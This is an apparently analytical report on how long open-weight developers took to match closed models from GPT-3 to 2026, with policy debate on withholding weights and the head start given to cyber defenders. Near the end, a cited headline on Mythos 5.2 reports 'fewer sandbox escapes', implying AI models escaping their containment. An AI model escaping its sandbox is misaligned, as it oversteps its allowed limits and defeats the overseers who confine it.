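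The three sponsored groups fit this ranking well, since they all had to wait for chips. EleutherAI is the clearest case because its code was ready first. With as many GPUs as Meta had, it could have done GPT-3's training in about six weeks at its usual efficiency, though failures would have made the run longer. If it had had such a cluster in March 2021, it might have released an open GPT-3 that summer. But even Black thought the group had at most a 50% chance of success, so engineering mattered too.

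Expertise is harder to separate from compute, because inexperienced teams use computing time on failures, as BigScience and Tsinghua did. A better team might have succeeded on BigScience's older chips, as OpenAI had. Cottier's forecast gives a rough idea of how much expertise mattered. Cottier expected the threefold saving from Chinchilla to let about 100 more developers train GPT-3-like models by August 2024 if money were the only obstacle, but only 20 after allowing for expertise.

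Meta's 17-month lag is much harder to blame on compute. Meta was one of the world's richest companies and eventually rented its GPUs, which it could presumably have done earlier. It also had experience with large models. Zhang and colleagues mention that it had already released ordinary models with up to 13 billion parameters and a 1.1-trillion-parameter sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google had enough engineers, data and compute before GPT-3 but had not realized how useful such a model would be.

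Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier (5 to 17 months) than experts would have expected. This is a weighted average of three figures: about 25 months from extrapolating how much compute language models had been using, about 2 months from a version of that extrapolation that allows for unusually large projects, and about 12 months from one researcher's opinion. The average therefore depends heavily on the weights Cottier chose. The most likely reason GPT-3 came early is that OpenAI was willing to spend more than anyone else on a single model. Part of the lag may be the time other developers needed to become willing to spend as much.

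Publicity probably shortened that time. OpenAI wrote a deliberately dull paper and published no blog post, and for six weeks few people outside the field noticed. Then early users of the API began posting examples on Twitter, especially of GPT-3 writing code. Google searches for the model were at 1–2% of their peak in early July 2020 and reached it in the week of 19 July. EleutherAI formed that month. Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months, but could not tell whether the publicity or the paper was responsible.

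The best test of whether compute or motive mattered more is the nine GPT-3-like models that other companies trained before OPT-175B and did not release. These companies had already paid for the compute and solved the engineering problems. AI21 could have cut the lag to 14 months by releasing Jurassic-1-Jumbo when it announced the model in August 2021. DeepMind could have cut it to about seven by releasing Gopher as soon as it was trained. AI21 sold access to its model instead, and DeepMind kept Gopher private, fearing it could do harm. Iulia Turc told Cottier that at Google, ethical concerns were "the single most important reason" for keeping models private.

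GPT-3-like weights therefore stayed private for two years because the groups that wanted to publish them lacked the compute, while companies with enough compute chose not to. Compute held back EleutherAI, BigScience and Tsinghua the most, followed by engineering and, far behind, text. The delivery date of the compute often mattered more than its price. For the release of open weights in general, rich companies' willingness to publish mattered at least as much as compute. Meta was the first to have both the chips and the wish to share such a model, and nobody there has publicly explained why it waited until the autumn of 2021 to start.

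## How quickly later closed models were matched

Open developers took two years to match GPT-3, longer than they took with later closed models. They matched OpenAI's GPT-4 in 14 to 16 months and its o1 in four to nine months. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind on one general index, but open models have mostly lagged further on tests of hacking ability and tests with private questions. Part of the apparent drop since GPT-3 comes from a change in how analysts measure the lag.

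### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, again without the weights. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times as much as GPT-3. Epoch compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By its count, DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched GPT-4 after about 14 months. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, which is not a statistically significant difference. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 128 when it came out in July 2024, so an open-weight model had passed GPT-4's score within about 16 months.

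Llama 3.1-405B also took more compute to train than GPT-4. Open groups took much longer to match GPT-4's size. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter count when it released the model, but the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, puts it at 1.8 trillion. By that figure, the first larger open-weight model was Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026, 40 months after GPT-4. Open models had outperformed GPT-4 long before then without being as large. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4's index score with about a sixth of the training compute.

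### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, which is a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and the full version in December. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview.

It is less clear whether R1 had caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that R1 was 12.1 points behind on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. By the study's measure, DeepSeek closed the gap after 8.5 months, with an updated R1 in May 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the updated R1 came within a point of the full o1, which was then less than six months old.

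### Averages over many models

The Epoch index gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and fits them all to the available scores at once. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would get 50%, as scaling01 explains, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. The standard formula for this kind of model is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

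On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and one with 160 would score 73%. Models can therefore be compared on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed and open scores to date over time, and estimated that open models reached the same score an average of 3.5 months later (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). The lag varied widely. Open models took 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

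Epoch AI's next estimate covered 1 January to 28 May 2026. For the best open-weight model available on each day, Epoch AI found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. The test was generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Requiring a higher score outright would raise the average lag to six months. Four months is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate, so the two figures are weak evidence that the gap widened.

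Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but its estimate is slightly less favourable to open models than Epoch AI's.

A spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared models on each benchmark separately instead of using a combined index. It set thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long the first open model took to reach each one after the first closed model did, which gave about 110 intervals. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap had been smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside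 hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores.

Cloutier and colleagues were more optimistic about open models. They divided the history into three eras, picked benchmarks typical of each, and timed how long open developers took to match the era's first leading closed model. In the latest era, of models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They concluded that the time halves with every era. That trend rests on three points, and the last one depends on which closed model they chose. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same benchmarks. An open model took six months to pass it, a fall of less than a third from the 8.5 months for o1.

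### Hacking ability

Open models have lagged further behind at hacking, which Epoch AI measures with a separate index first built from about fifteen benchmarks. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the model was four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It was less confident in the result for longer attacks because it had only a few simulated networks to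 test on.

### The newest figures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the latest comparison, dated 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

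Epoch AI's four-month average does not cover these models. The leading closed models have also improved since May, when the highest score in Epoch AI's data was 159. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Why the answers differ

The choice of benchmarks can change the measured lag severalfold. In July 2026, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American leaders on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to tasks with software tools and short programming problems. The same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind based on a preliminary estimate of its Epoch score.

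Kimi K3 was far behind the leading models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also has a broader measure of capability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on this measure in April 2026. That is twice the average lag Epoch AI found for that spring.

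Some of the difference comes from developers training their models for particular public tests. The larger gap on private benchmarks is the best evidence of this, and Epoch AI gives it as one reason its own figure may be too low. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than American ones do, but considers the Chinese models "genuinely strong". Kimi K3 could score higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for daily work.

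People also use "lag" to mean two things. It can mean how long open developers took to match a particular closed model, which doesn't change afterward. It can also mean how long ago closed models first reached the level of today's best open model, which grows until someone releases a better open model, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither figure predicts when open models will match today's leader. For example, scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would need 6.6 to 12.5 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. That is considerably longer than Kimi K3's lag on the same index.

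Analysts usually measure the gap from a closed model's release, although the developer may have finished the model months earlier. OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Measured from the end of that training, DeepSeek-V2 took about 21 months to match GPT-4. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, and Anthropic then gave it only to selected defenders of computer systems. Open developers also finish models before releasing them, but scaling01 thinks American laboratories' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true gap.

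### Why the lag became shorter

The best-supported explanation is that developers with money now choose to publish their models. In 2021 the companies that could afford a GPT-3 equivalent kept theirs private. Three years later Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with about 120 times GPT-3's compute and let people download it. Zhipu, which had supplied the GPUs for GLM-130B, now develops GLM-5.3 and related models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Baidu, one of the closed developers of 2021, gave up its commitment to closed models after R1 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Companies can reverse such decisions, as Meta did in April 2026 when it released Muse Spark only through an API.

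Money cannot be the whole explanation, because most open developers still have far less of it than their closed rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

Training on closed models' outputs probably accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas about 4 billion tokens from R1 were enough to give smaller models much of R1's ability. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 79.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that the technique can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

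Lambert thinks this kind of copying gets too much attention. Reasoning models also learn by trial and error in training environments, which are simulated tasks with checkable results. Leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and the developers behind them later buy the same ones at a steep discount. Lambert does not give prices, so it is hard to say how much this matters.

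Methods spread quickly too, and several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so others knew where to put their effort, much as they had after GPT-3 in 2020. But copying still takes work, and Zhipu and MiniMax use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

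Cheaper compute only partly explains how quickly open groups matched later closed models. It makes an existing model such as GPT-4 easier to match, but closed developers also use it to extend their lead.

Later models may also have been easier to match. In the most recent era SemiAnalysis defines, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first. More frequent releases tend to be smaller advances, which rivals can match sooner than a large one like GPT-3.

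### Comparing these lags with GPT-3's

The 23-month lag for GPT-3 is counted from its publication. Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average over many days, with the lag counted from the last day when the leading closed model was no better than the open one. Counting this way would have given a far shorter lag in 2022. OpenAI's customers had nothing clearly better than GPT-3 until instruction-tuned models became the default in January 2022. Counted from then, OPT-175B was only about three months behind when Meta released it in May. If models that outsiders could not use also count, the lag was at least six months, because Microsoft and Nvidia had announced a better model in October 2021.

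It is therefore misleading to say that the lag fell from 23 months to four. A fairer comparison times individual models from the closed one's release:

| Closed model | Release | Open or gated model that matched it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OPT-175B or BLOOM | 23 or 25 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 or Llama 3.1-405B | 14 or 16 |
| o1 (preview) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, first or updated version | 4 or 8.5 |
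| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 |

These lags were not all measured with the same tests. Epoch AI's data lists GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM without index scores, so its index does not extend back to 2020. The choice of benchmark could explain the differences among the last four rows, but not the fall from about two years to about half a year.

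## How much delay withholding weights bought

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3's weights with its paper in May 2020 delayed outsiders' access to a model of that scale by about two years. Meta released OPT-175B 23 months after the paper, but only to researchers it approved, and BLOOM came out after 25 months. Withholding the weights did little to slow companies that could train such a model themselves, and OpenAI's paper probably sped them up.

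### Who had to wait

Withholding the weights bought a delay of two years for people who wanted to study the inside of a model like GPT-3, alter it freely or run it without supervision. People who only wanted to use GPT-3 could apply to OpenAI for access from June 2020. Toby Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews, reported that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day by March 2021.

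Spammers may not have had to wait two years either. EleutherAI's GPT-J was free to download after 12 months. If a model of that size was good enough for their purposes, withholding GPT-3 delayed them by a year at most.

DeepMind and Google would have gained little from OpenAI's weights because they already had the chips and engineers they needed to build better models. A start-up could have gained more. AI21 began selling access to its own model in August 2021, and it might have entered the market up to 14 months earlier with OpenAI's weights and a permissive licence.

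OpenAI could not have kept outsiders waiting on its own. Other developers had trained nine GPT-3-like models by the time Meta released OPT-175B, and any of these developers could have ended the wait sooner by releasing its weights. Shevlane described OpenAI's approach as a "compute moat", in which a developer trains a model that few others can afford to train and controls its use through an API. This works without a monopoly as long as everyone who has a similar model also guards it against misuse. Other developers did so for a while. AI21's rules for users were very similar to OpenAI's, and in its terms of use the name AI21 often linked to OpenAI's charter by mistake.

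Companies that supply computing power can also weaken this kind of barrier. In March 2021 Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, criticized Google for giving EleutherAI free chips while promoting its own principles for responsible AI. He thought the arrangement let Google help create open models without being accountable for them.

OpenAI's lead over open groups lasted longer than people at the company expected. An employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron thought the lead would last "a year, at best", and EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* attributes an estimate of about six months to OpenAI. DeepMind finished Gopher after seven months, so both guesses were reasonable for a rich competitor, but they were much too low for open weights, partly because of a chip shortage unrelated to OpenAI's policy.

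### What OpenAI withheld and what it published

Weights are only one of four things a developer can hold back. The others are the training code and text, the methods, and the news that the model works. The effects in the last three rows are Cottier's estimates:

| What a developer can withhold | What OpenAI did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld them | Outsiders waited 23 to 25 months |
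| Training code and text | Withheld them | EleutherAI lost about three months and Meta about two weeks |
| Methods and settings | Published them | EleutherAI saved about two weeks |
| News that the model works | Published it about four months late | DeepMind and Google moved about six months faster |

Adding these figures together would double-count, because the two years already include any time EleutherAI and Meta lost because they lacked code. The figures also concern different people, since weights matter most to those who cannot train a large model, while news of a success matters most to those who can, because they learn from it what is worth paying for.

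OpenAI focused on the weights because it thought they were the hardest part for a malicious group to recreate. It did not think the paper contained any truly new insight. But Shevlane found that some researchers who worried about AI risk thought the paper was more dangerous than the model. It had shown everyone that a familiar design became far more capable when made much larger, which could leave the world less time to prepare for advanced AI. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI called OpenAI's demonstration "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever", and said that researchers had previously regarded scaling as silly.

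Shevlane argued that people in the field focused on weights because they tended to start from what they could control and then treat that as the source of the risk. A file that costs millions of dollars to produce is fairly easy to control. Papers are much harder to restrict, because researchers build their careers on them. OpenAI's choice to withhold the weights is therefore poor evidence that they were the most dangerous thing it had.

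### How much time silence could have bought

Cottier's estimates suggest that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret, similar models might have been delayed by roughly six months to a year. If knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind by six months, Gopher would otherwise have been ready around June 2021 instead of December 2020. GPT-3 also came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, so without it a model of that size might have appeared in about April 2021. However, the first estimate has an interval of 1 to 18 months, and the second measures how surprising GPT-3 was rather than how much it influenced other labs.

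Word of GPT-3 might have spread even if OpenAI had tried to keep it secret. Geoffrey Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, and Cottier could not rule out that inside knowledge of GPT-3 had encouraged DeepMind.

Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing it. Testing the model and writing the paper would have taken about three months, which leaves a deliberate delay of about four. The dates are guesses, but Cameron confirmed to Shevlane that OpenAI had delayed the paper out of concern about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Cameron thought the delay was too short to matter much ("it's months, it doesn't really count") and recalled that waiting was stressful because a competitor might publish first.

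The API then drew the attention that OpenAI's researchers had tried to avoid, since the company was now selling a product and needed customers. Shevlane found that tweets about GPT-3 rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours in mid-July 2020. Releasing the weights would probably have attracted at least as much attention. The publicity, which Rethink Priorities considered the biggest cause of faster replication, therefore resulted from letting people use GPT-3 at all rather than from choosing an API.

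### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI was the first of the open groups to explain at length why it wanted to release such a model. InfoQ (July 2021) reported that Leahy had posted the group's justification on its blog.

The post argues that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed how simple the model was to build. The post also assumes that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would do more than 99% of the harm. They would presumably have the money to train their own model, so withholding the weights would stop only the less dangerous actors.

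Neither percentage is based on data. The post also argues that if volunteers with donated computing could build a GPT-3, almost anyone could. But EleutherAI's largest model at the time was the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and the group never trained one as large as GPT-3. The argument is stronger for governments and large companies, several of which had trained models of that scale.

EleutherAI had a stronger argument about safety research. Researchers need a model's weights to find out how it works inside, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. GPT-3 had existed for a year without causing a catastrophe, so the group considered models of that size safe enough to study in the open. It would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

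The post also compares language models to Photoshop. Society learned to live with doctored photographs without banning the software, and troll farms were already cheap to run without AI. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy predicted that such models would become commonplace whatever EleutherAI did. He thought the group's main contribution would be to let academics study them.

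### The case for an API

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) makes the most careful case for withholding weights. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch what users do, block those who break its rules and remove an ability that proves harmful. It can do none of this once it has released the weights. OpenAI freely allowed some uses of GPT-3, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

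Shevlane doubted that a developer could get the same control by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that was often offensive. They released the weights but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. People either couldn't use the model at all or found substitute code online and could then use the model for anything.

Customers could not inspect GPT-3's internals through the API OpenAI launched in 2020, so people who wanted to study them had to wait for another model. The API could in principle have served safety researchers too. Shevlane suggested that they could send the developer a program for analysing the model's internals and get back the results, or that the developer could give deeper access to researchers it trusted. This would have answered much of EleutherAI's objection.

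Critics also complained that an API concentrates power in the company that runs it. Shevlane replied that people who download a model can use it freely but have no say in how others use it. A government could give the public a say by setting rules for access. No government had done so for GPT-3, and OpenAI set the rules itself.

### What people did with the two years

OpenAI used the time to learn how customers behaved and to improve its models. It let customers fine-tune GPT-3 starting in December 2021 and made instruction-tuned models the default a month later. Academics used the API for research, and even Leahy agreed in an interview with Shevlane that the API was in some ways more open than releasing weights that hardly anyone could run.

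There is much less evidence that governments prepared for open models. Shevlane found that between 2019 and 2021 policymakers were not openly considering any controls on the spread of AI. The European Union's draft AI Act dealt mainly with companies that provided AI services. OpenAI's decision gave governments about two years' notice that anyone would be able to download a GPT-3-scale model, and they seem to have done little with that time.

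It is hard to say how much harm the delay prevented, because misuse of open models leaves few records. Meta and BigScience could not see what people did with OPT-175B or BLOOM on their own computers, so they might never have known if misuse was common. By 2022 OpenAI was also selling better models, so a spammer who could get past its checks had little reason to run BLOOM on eight expensive GPUs.

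The delay also hindered research. Cottier guessed that wider access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would at least double the amount of relevant research, but speed up progress on practical tasks by only half a month, with an interval of zero to two months. Cottier's estimate was small because other large models became widely accessible soon afterward and researchers could already study a model's behaviour through an API. An API was little help for studying what happens inside a model, so researchers who needed a large model for that work largely lost the two years.

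### Whether secrecy provoked the open projects

All four open groups cited the restrictions on GPT-3 as a reason for their work. In a statement published by US Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Stella Biderman recalled that EleutherAI's founders thought the "non-release of the technology stifled innovation" and research. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access had held back work on bias and toxicity. BigScience and the Tsinghua group also objected to how few people could use such models.

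Groups have an interest in giving public-spirited reasons for their work, and these groups also had other reasons. EleutherAI's own history mentions boredom during the pandemic, and CoreWeave wanted someone to test its hardware. Still, Meta would probably not have built a copy of GPT-3 with the same number of parameters if it could have downloaded the original.

Outsiders still waited two years despite this reaction, but it produced the Pile, which EleutherAI built because OpenAI had kept its training text private. If OpenAI had released that text, volunteers would have had less reason to spend months collecting their own, and the other developers who trained on the Pile might have used OpenAI's text instead.

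In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that for the next five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately release its own. Open developers took longer than that to match GPT-4, at 14 to 16 months, but have mostly stayed within a year of the best models since.

### Adaptation buffers

The argument for delay has since shifted from keeping models away from bad actors to using the time before bad actors get them. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responded to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to stop dangerous models from spreading. Toner agreed that terrorists might one day use AI to attack power grids or make biological weapons, but thought permanent restrictions would fail.

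The cost of the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls. For example, the cost of computing for GPT-3's final training run fell from about $12 million to about $162,000 by the end of 2024. Toner compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

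Toner called the time between a leading model and widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies know during this time what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can prepare by helping power companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by temporarily holding models back, and researchers can do so by predicting dangerous abilities sooner. Toner warned that the buffer could still be too short if AI advances very quickly, and did not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

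The two years open groups took to replicate GPT-3 was a long delay by later standards. It is hard to judge whether announcing a result does more good than harm. By publishing its paper, OpenAI warned society what was coming, which made the delay useful, but it also gave competitors the same information. DeepMind avoided encouraging competitors by staying silent about Gopher for a long time, so nobody was warned.

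Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favored preparation over delay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They thought that restrictions could now cause a delay of at most a few months, and that governments would need increasingly harsh ones to maintain even that. A single discovery that made training cheaper could also end the delay abruptly. DeepMind's 2022 finding, which cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by up to two-thirds, was a mild example.

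Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that defenders have coped with powerful public tools before. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to find ones that make it fail, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. They are free to download, and software makers use them to fix their own products. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, but schools, hospitals and small government agencies would need support to use the extra time.

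### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model on much the same grounds. Quartz (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws without human help, better than all but the most skilled security researchers. Anthropic gave it to companies that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco among the partners and says the purpose is to give defenders a "head start".

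This was stricter than OpenAI's treatment of GPT-3. OpenAI withheld the weights but wanted as many suitable customers as it could serve, while Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available even through an API. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card, a detailed description of a model, without selling the model. Anthropic aimed to eventually offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. Simon Willison, a programmer who was not among the chosen partners, thought that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

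Mythos Preview's head start is likely to be much shorter than GPT-3's two years. If Chinese developers take the 6.6 to 12.5 months that scaling01 projects, they will match it between late October 2026 and late April 2027. Defenders may have a little longer, because open models have mostly lagged further at hacking than on general tests.

Defenders may also get better tools before attackers catch up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it is better at finding flaws. Toner thought using the newest AI to defend against older AI would work only to some extent and in some cases.

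Six months after the announcement, software makers and security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treated it as the point when AI's risks to computer security began to materialize. Emergency security teams were strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures are consistent both with defenders using their head start and with that head start running out, because a published flaw helps attackers until someone installs the fix.
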